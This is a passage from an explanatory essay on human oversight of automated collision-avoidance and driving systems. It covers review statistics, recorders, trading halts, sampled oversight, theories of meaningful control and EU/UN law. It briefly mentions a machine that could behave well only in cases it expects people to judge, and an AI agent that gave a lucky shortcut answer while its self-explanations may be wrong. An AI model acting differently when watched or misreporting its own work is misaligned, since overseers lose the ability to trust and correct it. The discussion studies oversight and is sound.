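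A live supervisor may also go from bored to rushed within seconds. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, reviewed decades of research on human error for HEART, a method safety engineers use to estimate how likely mistakes are. They report that boredom makes an error about 1.4 times as likely, and time pressure about 11 times as likely. A person who misjudges 1% of cases without time pressure might therefore misjudge 11% in a hurry. Later review removes most of the time pressure but can be just as boring.

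Finally, a supervisor tends to fail in the same situations as the machine. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from research on software reliability to show why multiplying the two average error rates can be misleading. Let *b* be the probability that the machine errs in a given situation and *t* the probability that the checker misses the error. Averaged over all situations, the probability that an error gets past both is

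$$P_{\text{escape}} = \bar{b}\,\bar{t} + \text{Cov}(b,t)$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive if situations that are hard for the machine are also hard for the checker. Suppose 1% of driving takes place in fog, where the car errs once in 100 decisions and the driver misses 90% of its errors. In clear weather the car errs once in 10,000 decisions and the driver misses 10%. Averaged over all driving, the driver's miss rate is only 10.8%, but half of the car's errors occur in fog. The driver therefore misses half of the errors that actually happen, nearly five times the 10.8% average.

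Seeing the machine's answer first can make this worse. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Designers could get an independent check by having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, but there is rarely time for this in an emergency.

### How many failures happen before a fix

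Reviewers usually find a fault only after it has occurred, which can take a long time if it is rare. Suppose it occurs on a fraction *r* of trips. The chance that it never occurs in *n* trips is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*rn*). For a 95% chance of at least one occurrence, this must fall to 5%:

$$e^{-rn}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

A fault that affects one trip in 100,000 has a 95% chance of showing up within about 300,000 trips, which is 3 divided by the fault rate. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the same calculation to test driving without a fatal accident, and notes that the 3 becomes 9.21 for 99.99% confidence. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers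 do. At its mid-2025 pace of two million miles a week, Waymo would take more than two and a half years to cover that distance, which American drivers together cover in about 45 minutes.

*Certified Control* adds that any change to the code invalidates this evidence. That is too strict for minor changes, but mileage alone cannot show whether a change is minor. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) similarly notes that such estimates often assume a constant failure rate, which software updates and new environments can alter. For instance, Waymo's school-bus fault came from a software release, so the millions of miles driven before that release could not have revealed it.

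A fault can also occur without anyone noticing. Let *s* be the share of failures that reviewers notice, and *k* the number they must notice before they act. On average, it takes 1/*s* failures for them to notice one, and *k*/*s* to notice *k*. If the fleet makes *N* trips a day and repair takes *D* days, the expected number of failures before the fix is

$$H=\frac{k}{s}+rND$$

Two hypothetical fleets have the same fault, which affects one trip in 100,000. Reviewers notice 20% of the failures, act after noticing three, and need 30 days to repair the fault.

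| | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Trips per day | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Days for a 95% chance of at least one failure | 150 | 3 |
| Average days until reviewers notice three | 750 | 15 |
| Failures by then | 15 | 15 |
| Further failures during repair | 0.6 | 30 |
| Total failures before the fix | 15.6 | 45 |

The large fleet is fixed after 45 days and the small fleet after 780, but the large fleet has nearly three times as many failures before its fix. The two fleets benefit from different improvements. If reviewers noticed 80% of failures instead of 20%, the small fleet's total would fall from 15.6 to 4.4, but the large fleet's only from 45 to 34. Taking the large fleet off the road during the repair would cut its total to 15.

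Without any fix, the fault would cause about 37 failures in the small fleet and 1,826 in the large one over five years. Supervisors who caught half of them would leave about 18 and 913. Later review would leave 16 and 45, provided the repair works. In the large fleet, review therefore leaves about one-twentieth as many failures as live supervision, even though it prevents none of the first 15. In the small fleet, the choice of method makes little difference.

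Live supervision works better than later review when errors rarely repeat. Suppose a fault would occur only five times in a system's life. Reviewers who notice one failure in five, and act only after noticing three, would probably never act. A live supervisor could still stop half of these failures, even without knowing that they had a common cause.

### What the model of review leaves out

The model spreads failures evenly over time, but cars that run the same software can all fail at once. If a new release made every car misread a dark traffic light, one power cut could cause hundreds of failures within an hour, before reviewers had processed the first report. Operators can reduce this risk by installing new software on a few cars first, so that an unproven release causes only as many failures as it would in a small fleet.

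It also counts every failure equally. Waiting for 15 failures may be reasonable when the failure is a car stopping in an awkward place, but not when it is an airliner hitting another aircraft. Where a single failure can kill many people, or scatter debris that threatens other satellites for years, reviewers must learn from near misses. But people often don't report near misses, so *s* may be close to zero for the events that could warn reviewers before any harm is done.

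Reviewers also know how the event ended, which changes how they judge the decision. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists accounts of real cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each account had two versions, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

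This *hindsight bias* could lead reviewers to change the wrong thing. A braking threshold that was right given the information available can look too high after a crash, and engineers who lower it may cause many false activations. A bad decision that ended well by luck may get no attention. To reduce the bias, an organisation could show reviewers only the information the system or operator had at the time, and mix accidents with similar cases that ended safely.

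### What the recorders keep

A cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversations, radio calls, and sounds such as alarms and engine noise. For many years, US rules required it to keep only the last two hours. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that the recorder had recorded over the approach by the time the airline's officials learned how serious the event was. FAA says accident investigators listed 14 overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and have had at least 14 more cases since.

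Newly built American airliners have had to carry 25-hour voice recorders since May 2025, and Congress has given airlines until May 2030 to install them in existing aircraft. The flight data recorder, a separate device that logs measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions, has long kept about 25 hours of data.

The NTSB often retrieves the voice recording after an accident. The FAA may obtain it for an investigation, but may not use it to fine pilots or act against their licences. It has no control over what owners do with a recorder once they get it back. Pilots' unions objected that recording 25 hours of conversation gives employers and prosecutors more to misuse, and some commenters feared that crews would speak less openly. Both are drawbacks, since open conversation between pilots is itself a safeguard. Limiting what employers may do with the recordings could reduce both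 without going back to two-hour recordings.

Cars keep far less data. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) sets rules for devices that record data such as speed, braking and throttle position just before a crash. The older standard requires five seconds of data at two readings a second, and the new one requires 20 seconds at ten. Most manufacturers must meet the new standard on a quarter of their recorder-equipped cars from September 2028 and on all of them from September 2031. At 100 km/h, a car travels 14 metres between readings under the old standard and 2.8 metres under the new one. A 0.15-second difference in when the brakes come on is enough to decide whether a car passes the emergency braking test, but the old readings are too far apart to show it.

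The recorder constantly overwrites its data unless something like a crash triggers it to save them, so a car that brakes for a shadow and isn't hit will usually leave no record in it. Recording more seconds of data will help investigators understand crashes but do little to reveal false activations.

Under US law, the saved data belongs to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. Anyone else needs a legal exception to access it, such as one for safety research that does not identify the owner or the car. The standard applies only to cars that have a recorder. Carmakers warned NHTSA that they might disable some recorders if it kept the original 2027 deadline. The agency gave this as one reason for the delay.

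A separate *data storage system for automated driving* records timestamped entries that show whether a person or the machine was driving. UN Regulation 157 requires one in cars with automated lane keeping, and national law governs access to the data. A note in the regulation suggests storing 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. The United States has no equivalent rule, and in May 2026 NHTSA declined to adopt an engineering standard for such systems as part of its crash-recorder rule.

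Knowing who was driving helps settle who was responsible, but it does not show what the software detected. In the Tempe crash, investigators could see how the software's classification of the pedestrian changed because Uber had kept its own detailed logs. None of these recorder rules would have required Uber to keep them.

### Knowing what happened and knowing why

Reviewers may not be able to tell why software made a decision, even from detailed logs. Investigators could reconstruct the event from Uber's logs, but the logs did not show which features of the sensor data led the software to first classify the pedestrian as a vehicle. A program that has learned to classify objects from examples contains no written rule that an engineer can look up.

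Investigators can sometimes find out by experiment why the software classified an object as it did. They rerun the same software on the recording, then change one thing at a time, such as the lighting or the bicycle, and see when the classification changes. This requires the original sensor data and the exact version of the software, and a car's crash recorder keeps neither. The results explain only the cases tested, so engineers need many variations before they can predict how the software will treat other pedestrians.

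More data can make the review harder. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe five AI agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. To check one line of output, a reviewer would have to read messages as long as a research paper. Asking the system to explain itself is faster, but Passi and Singh warn that these explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

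They also report a case in which checking the result alone would have missed the error. Biologists asked an agent to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. The agent used one fly's speed for the whole group, and its answer was acceptable only because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. A collision avoidance system can likewise avoid one obstacle for the wrong reason, then hit the next. Reviewers who study only collisions would miss the error in the first encounter.

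### Stopping the process so that people can decide

In some systems, people can gain time by stopping the process. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Computers can trade far faster than people can follow, but during a halt people can look for errors and decide what to do next.

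In the supervision model, a halt gives people time to raise *q* and often lowers *c*, because a wrong pause usually does less harm than a wrong decision. A halt works only if the process can stop safely. A driverless car waiting behind a school bus can stay there, but one that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and an airliner on a collision course cannot stop at all.

The halt also needs a reliable trigger. EDPS warns against assuming that an automated system will detect when it cannot handle a situation and hand over to a person. The stock market rule avoids this problem because its trigger is the index, not the trading programs' estimates of their own reliability. A fleet operator could adopt a similar rule, such as taking every car off the motorway whenever three enter closed lanes on the same day. In the review model, that would eliminate the failures during repair.

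A badly chosen trigger for a halt can cause the trouble the halt is meant to contain. China introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had ended trading early on two days. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. Operators of automated vehicles might also try to avoid a halt, because a company that would lose its motorway service after three reported incidents has a reason not to report the third.

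### Letting people judge a sample

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way to use human judgement when people have no time to intervene. For every decision, the machine predicts what a human overseer would say about it if asked, and acts on that prediction. The overseer actually judges a small random sample of cases, and can take hours or days to do so. These judgements provide training data for the machine and show how accurate its predictions are. The sample must be unpredictable to the machine, which could otherwise behave well only in the cases people will judge.

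In emergency braking, the software would predict within milliseconds whether a careful person would approve of braking. People would judge a few recorded cases later, without time pressure, so a group could deliberate instead of one person deciding alone. Christiano acknowledges that the software can still predict wrongly and that it will repeat any mistake the overseers would make.

A random sample would reveal very few rare errors. Christiano's example is a sample of 0.001%, or one decision in 100,000. If the machine errs once in a million decisions, the sample would contain one error for every 100 billion decisions the machine made. At the same sampling rate, reviewers would see about two of Starlink's manoeuvres every six months. They would find more errors by sampling doubtful cases more heavily. If software could pick out 1% of decisions that contained half the errors, a sample from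 that 1% would contain 50 times as many errors as a random sample of the same size. Reviewers would still need a smaller random sample to find errors the software missed.

The people judging the sample may also overlook rare errors, and asking several of them does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) had people label images and combined up to seven judgements of each. Combining judgements generally reduced mistakes, but when only 10% of the images contained the target, individuals missed more than half of the targets and the combined judgements missed even more. For example, if seven people each independently miss 55% of errors, a majority vote misses 61%.

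Organisers can counteract this in ways that are impractical on the road, by planting known errors in the sample so that reviewers see errors more often, and by choosing what feedback to give. In a road-hazard experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, rarity made people miss more hazards only when the researchers told them after each trial whether they had been right. A driver supervising a reliable car gets such feedback constantly, because almost every time the driver decides not to intervene, nothing bad happens.

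Christiano also suggests a test of whether predicted judgements are better than a live operator's. Researchers would record real cases, have people deliberate over them at length, and compare how well the machine and a hurried operator predict the verdicts. If the machine does better, giving the operator the final say will produce more decisions that people would reject after careful thought.

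## Whether advance and retrospective control count as human control

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether people would be in control of decisions made by software, even if it can predict people's considered verdicts better than a hurried operator can. Most of them write about weapons or AI in general, so their arguments don't always apply to cars and aircraft.

### Control as a real chance to intervene

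Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that anyone can keep morally meaningful control over weapons that use AI to choose targets, even when a person approves each strike. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person controls a lethal decision in a morally meaningful way only if they know enough to foresee the outcome, make up their own mind and take responsibility.
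2. AI targeting weakens these capacities. Operators tend to accept the machine's suggestion, cannot see how the software reached it, and may have only seconds to respond.
3. Putting a person in or on the loop therefore does not guarantee meaningful control.

More time alone would not solve the problems in the second premise. Operators learn what a machine is likely to do by working with it, and Schwarz points out that frequent software updates can prevent them from learning to predict it reliably. For example, a supervisor would have had no reason to expect Waymo's cars to begin driving past stopped school buses after the company's August 2025 software release.

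The first premise fits collision avoidance less well. Schwarz thinks killing should remain morally difficult, and values a soldier's ability to show mercy when the rules don't require it. People agree beforehand that two airliners should not collide, so the last few seconds usually require little moral judgement.

Schwarz still sees meaningful human control as a useful legal concept, because it can preserve a minimum of human involvement while armed forces push for more autonomy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, calling for a well-implemented human in the loop wherever AI takes part in safety-critical decisions, and no AI at all where the risks are too great. Auto GCAS, which rescues unconscious pilots, is a good reason not to extend that rule to all automation. The rule could exempt emergencies in which nobody can respond, but those are the cases in dispute.

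A person who can respond may still contribute very little. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) measures the contribution by treating the person as a source that a computer consults during a calculation. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if the person's answer affects which results remain possible, and stopping the machine does not count as a result. The paper uses the term "trivial monitoring" for arrangements where the person can only stop the machine, such as a route planner that offers the driver one route to accept or reject. If the planner offered several routes, the driver's choice would settle the result. Chiodo and colleagues prefer an arrangement in which the planner consults the driver repeatedly about when to leave and where to stop.

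Chiodo and colleagues class the operator of Uber's test car as a trivial monitor. The label is misleading here, because stopping is often all that collision avoidance requires. An operator who braked in time in Tempe would have saved the pedestrian's life, and they themselves call the power to stop a crucial safety role. By contrast, a Waymo in Austin made a real query when it asked a remote agent whether a school bus had its signals on, and the agent's answer led the car to pass the bus. Their scheme measures how much influence a person has, but not whether that influence does any good.

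### Control as carrying out someone's will

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, defends the opposite view. He argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon that nobody can watch or recall:

1. Machines execute processes. They do not make decisions, so an unsupervised weapon has not taken a decision away from anyone.
2. People control a tool if they understand it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and can restrict its use accordingly.
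3. They can gain that understanding and set those restrictions before they release the weapon.
4. They can therefore have meaningful control without being able to intervene afterwards.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander would keep it away from farmland and building sites, or release it at night when farmers are at home, and could require several sensors to agree before it fires. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says the commander still controlled the weapon, just as a soldier controls a grenade without controlling where every fragment goes. He cares about the "policy loop", where people set the rules, rather than the "firing loop", where the weapon follows them.

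Wood calls such a weapon *will-extending*, because it carries out what its user has decided. A *will-offloading* system leads its user to hand the decision over to it. His example is software that recommends targets to an officer. The officer makes every final choice, but he sees the recommendation first, trusts it more than his own judgement and ends up only confirming it. Wood doesn't think all decision-support software has this effect, since design and training can make a difference.

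This distinction can reverse the usual ranking, in which a human in the loop has more control than a human on the loop. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired the missile themselves, but they had learned to trust the classification on their screen. In Wood's terms, they offloaded their will. A fighter pilot who leaves Auto GCAS switched on has decided not to hit the ground, so an automatic recovery carries out that decision even if the pilot is unconscious.

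TCAS is harder to classify. A pilot who obeys an advisory without question resembles Wood's officer, but has a good reason to obey, because the other crew's safety depends on it. The pilot can also accept the rule long before any emergency. Obedience can therefore extend a person's will if they adopted the rule with some understanding of where it fails.

Wood's argument depends heavily on that understanding. He assumes that users act in good faith and know the system's limits, and he excludes systems that keep learning in the field. In 2003 the evidence that Patriot misclassified aircraft had not reached the people who used it, so they did not know its limits. The assumption that users know the limits is also mostly false for car owners, who don't choose when emergency braking starts and can't confine it to roads where it works well. A car's braking system extends the will of its manufacturer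 and regulator more than its driver's. Waymo is closer to Wood's commander, because it can keep its whole fleet off freeways.

Wood also rejects the tracking condition, under which a system must respond to the relevant human reasons. He imagines a thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels. The owner puts on a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office, which harms a visiting colleague whose illness makes cold dangerous. The thermostat had no way to take the colleague into account. Wood concludes that the owner controlled it perfectly well but forgot to change the setting.

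If a car brakes for a shadow, Wood's view implies that the manufacturer controlled the car but set it up badly, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the car was not under meaningful control in that situation. They disagree partly about what "control" means. An advantage of Wood's usage is that a manufacturer cannot escape blame by pointing out that its product did something unexpected. Tracking is more useful to engineers because it gives them a test of how the car would behave if the facts were different. A braking system can follow its settings exactly and still be dangerous, so meeting Wood's criterion should not be enough to certify it.

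### Whether a later correction can reach back

Manheim and Homewood class later review as oversight rather than control, but they recognise that some errors remain correctable for a while. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment can sometimes reverse it at an acceptable cost. A satellite operator can likewise use some fuel to reverse an unnecessary manoeuvre, as long as the satellite has not hit anything in the meantime. In these cases a later correction gives people control over the outcome of a decision already made, but no comparable correction is possible after a collision.

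The prospect of a review can still influence the original decision. Manheim and Homewood note that after-the-fact methods give managers a reason to reduce risks beforehand, as well as helping to prevent repetition and warning other companies. For the same reason, they see a strong case against letting companies settle claims over accidents without disclosing them. An engineer who expects an inquiry may choose a braking threshold more carefully. This influence comes from the engineer's expectation before the crash, so an inquiry that nobody expected can only affect later decisions.

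A review can also change who is responsible for what happens next. It can find a person who met the tracing condition, but it cannot make anyone meet it retroactively. But once it has revealed a fault, anyone who keeps the system running does so knowingly. Waymo left its cars on the road for weeks after diagnosing the school-bus fault, and responsibility for violations in those weeks is much easier to trace than responsibility for the first violation.

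Manheim and Homewood warn that after-the-fact methods are not enough on their own where accidents can kill. In fieldwork on AI agents in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh found that setting limits beforehand, monitoring during the work and auditing afterwards were each necessary, and that each had weaknesses.

### Where tracking and tracing come apart

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) says that meaningful human control is supposed to be the kind of control that avoids *responsibility gaps*, situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The tracking and tracing conditions lead to different conclusions about several of the systems discussed so far.

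| System | Tracking: does it respond to the relevant reasons? | Tracing: does someone understand it and answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Mostly. It responds to converging aircraft, but not to a pilot's plan to level off | Partly. Regulators chose the rule of obedience, but four of five PSA pilots did not know where advisories stop |
| ACAS X | Yes in most simulations, but less well where the engineers' model left something out, such as parallel approaches | Yes. Engineers set the penalties and studied the results |
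| Auto GCAS | Yes. It waits until a capable pilot would have pulled up | Yes. Test pilots helped to set the threshold, and pilots can switch the system off |
| Automatic emergency braking | Partly. It prevents about half of rear-end crashes, but sometimes brakes for nothing | Partly. Manufacturers understand the trigger, but drivers usually don't |
| Uber's test car | No. It discarded a pedestrian's path whenever it reclassified her | Partly. The operator knew she had to watch, but perhaps not how badly people perform that task |
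| Waymo | Usually, judging by its crash record, but not around school buses in autumn 2025 | Yes, once the company had diagnosed the fault |
| Starlink | Partly. Satellites avoid very small risks, but may stay put when poor data hide a large one | Yes. SpaceX chose the threshold and has changed it |
| Patriot in 2003 | No. It classified two friendly aircraft as missiles | No. Testers had found such errors, but the crews had not learned about them |

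In early November 2025, Waymo had diagnosed its school-bus fault but not finished fixing it. Its cars met the tracing condition but not the tracking condition, because it was clear who was responsible for the fault, but this did not protect children crossing the road.

A braking network that learns from examples might respond correctly to every obstacle it meets although nobody understands where it would fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable, so a good record alone would not satisfy them. *CARE-Drive* (2026) describes one way to look for evidence of responsiveness, which is to give an AI driving model explicit human reasons and check whether its decisions change in a systematic, understandable way. This tests tracking by observing the model's decisions, but it cannot show that anybody understands the model well enough to answer for it.

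Every judgement in the tracking column also depends on whose reasons count. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) sorts a driver's reasons into moral (such as obeying the law), strategic (getting home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). Emergency braking that activates as a driver is about to overtake a slow lorry does not respond to the driver's tactical reason, even if it does what its engineers intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the tracking condition and still disagree about which reasons a system should follow.

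### A supervisor with one second to act

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for control that apply to anyone who oversees an AI system. *Causal power* means being able to make a relevant difference. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what would help. *Self-control* means being able to choose an action and carry it out, and *fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk. The paper defines moral responsibility as the first three together.

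Sterz and colleagues do not think one second is in principle too short for a supervisor to act to prevent an accident. In their example, someone sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex, which they count as a real decision. They admit that others might call it an instinctive reaction, in which case the person would not meet their definition of self-control unless that definition were loosened slightly.

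The robot's supervisor has an easy task, because they have one thing to notice and one safe response. A driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and already has a foot over the brake might also meet all four conditions, since the fastest average time in the takeover experiments was 0.69 seconds. But a driver who needs 1.5 seconds lacks causal power, even if they fully understand what is happening.

Epistemic access is usually harder to get in that second. A supervisor who must work out whether the car is about to brake by itself has more to understand than one who only has to see a pedestrian. According to the FAA, a pilot typically takes five seconds to become aware of a collision course, so a pilot with one second could act only on an alert or an instruction.

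The supervisor may have lost self-control long before the second in which they have to act. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of driverless cars, a job so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. A supervisor doesn't need time to have good intentions, but an employer can undermine them. For example, staff who have to file a report every time they override the machine may let a doubtful decision stand.

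Nearly all the preparation for that second has therefore happened earlier, when someone put the button within reach, made sure that stopping is safe and taught the supervisor when to press it. The supervisor's reflex, much like the machine's response, carries out a decision that people made in advance. The supervisor adds a second way of detecting danger, which is valuable if they notice something the sensors miss.

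### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, relies on real-time intervention. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as the circumstances require, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list, although the Act contains little about the overseer's intentions.

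Chiodo and colleagues argue that "effective" oversight requires more than the power to stop the machine. Their reading is persuasive for decisions about credit or jobs, where an official has time to question the software, but less so for emergencies, particularly since Article 14 lists a stop button among its oversight measures.

JOLT Digest, published by Harvard's law and technology journal, warns that requiring oversight nobody can provide could also make merely operating the system a breach of duty, leaving the operator as a "liability sponge" for its defects. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. It also conflicts with Sterz and colleagues' account, on which a person without causal power is not morally responsible.

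Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases. Workers had developed a fatal cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove which exposure had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. A court could similarly divide liability between an operator and a manufacturer when it cannot separate their contributions. The precedent is shaky because Parliament reversed the proportional rule for that cancer within months and let victims claim the full amount from any responsible employer.

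Article 14 of the EU AI Act largely does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI from most of the Act's duties when it is part of a product that certain other EU safety laws already govern, including the laws on vehicle approval and civil aviation. The Act instead amends those laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes detailed rules under them for AI safety components. Article 14 can therefore still influence future rules for cars.

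Some collision avoidance systems fall outside the Act for other reasons. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which probably includes TCAS. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as Patriot.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for many high-risk duties and August 2027 for those on AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The package was still a proposal when Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) described it in *AI Agents Under EU Law* in April. They also reported that the technical standard meant to spell out human oversight was a working draft, planned to be finished at the end of 2026.

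### What sector law relies on

The rules that do govern these vehicles give humans different roles. The duty to obey TCAS is a form of advance control that the pilot carries out. UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, relies on the driver to intervene in real time.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems, which the World Forum adopted in June 2026, combines advance and retrospective control. Before approval, a manufacturer must present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the conditions in which it will drive. The manufacturer must also have an organisation capable of managing safety throughout the system's life. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor their performance and report safety problems to the authorities.

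A safety case is only as good as its assumptions. If a safety case for Uber's test car had left out pedestrians away from crosswalks, it would have missed the danger in Tempe. A later software release can also undermine a safety case that was sound when the car was approved, as Waymo's school-bus fault illustrates. Monitoring in service is supposed to catch such problems, but it works only if manufacturers look for dangerous behaviour that causes no crash and authorities are willing to restrict the cars when a repair fails.

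Under the 1958 agreement on vehicle rules, a new UN regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of being notified. This one would then take effect in early 2027. The United States is not a party to the agreement, so the regulation will not apply to Waymo's cars there.
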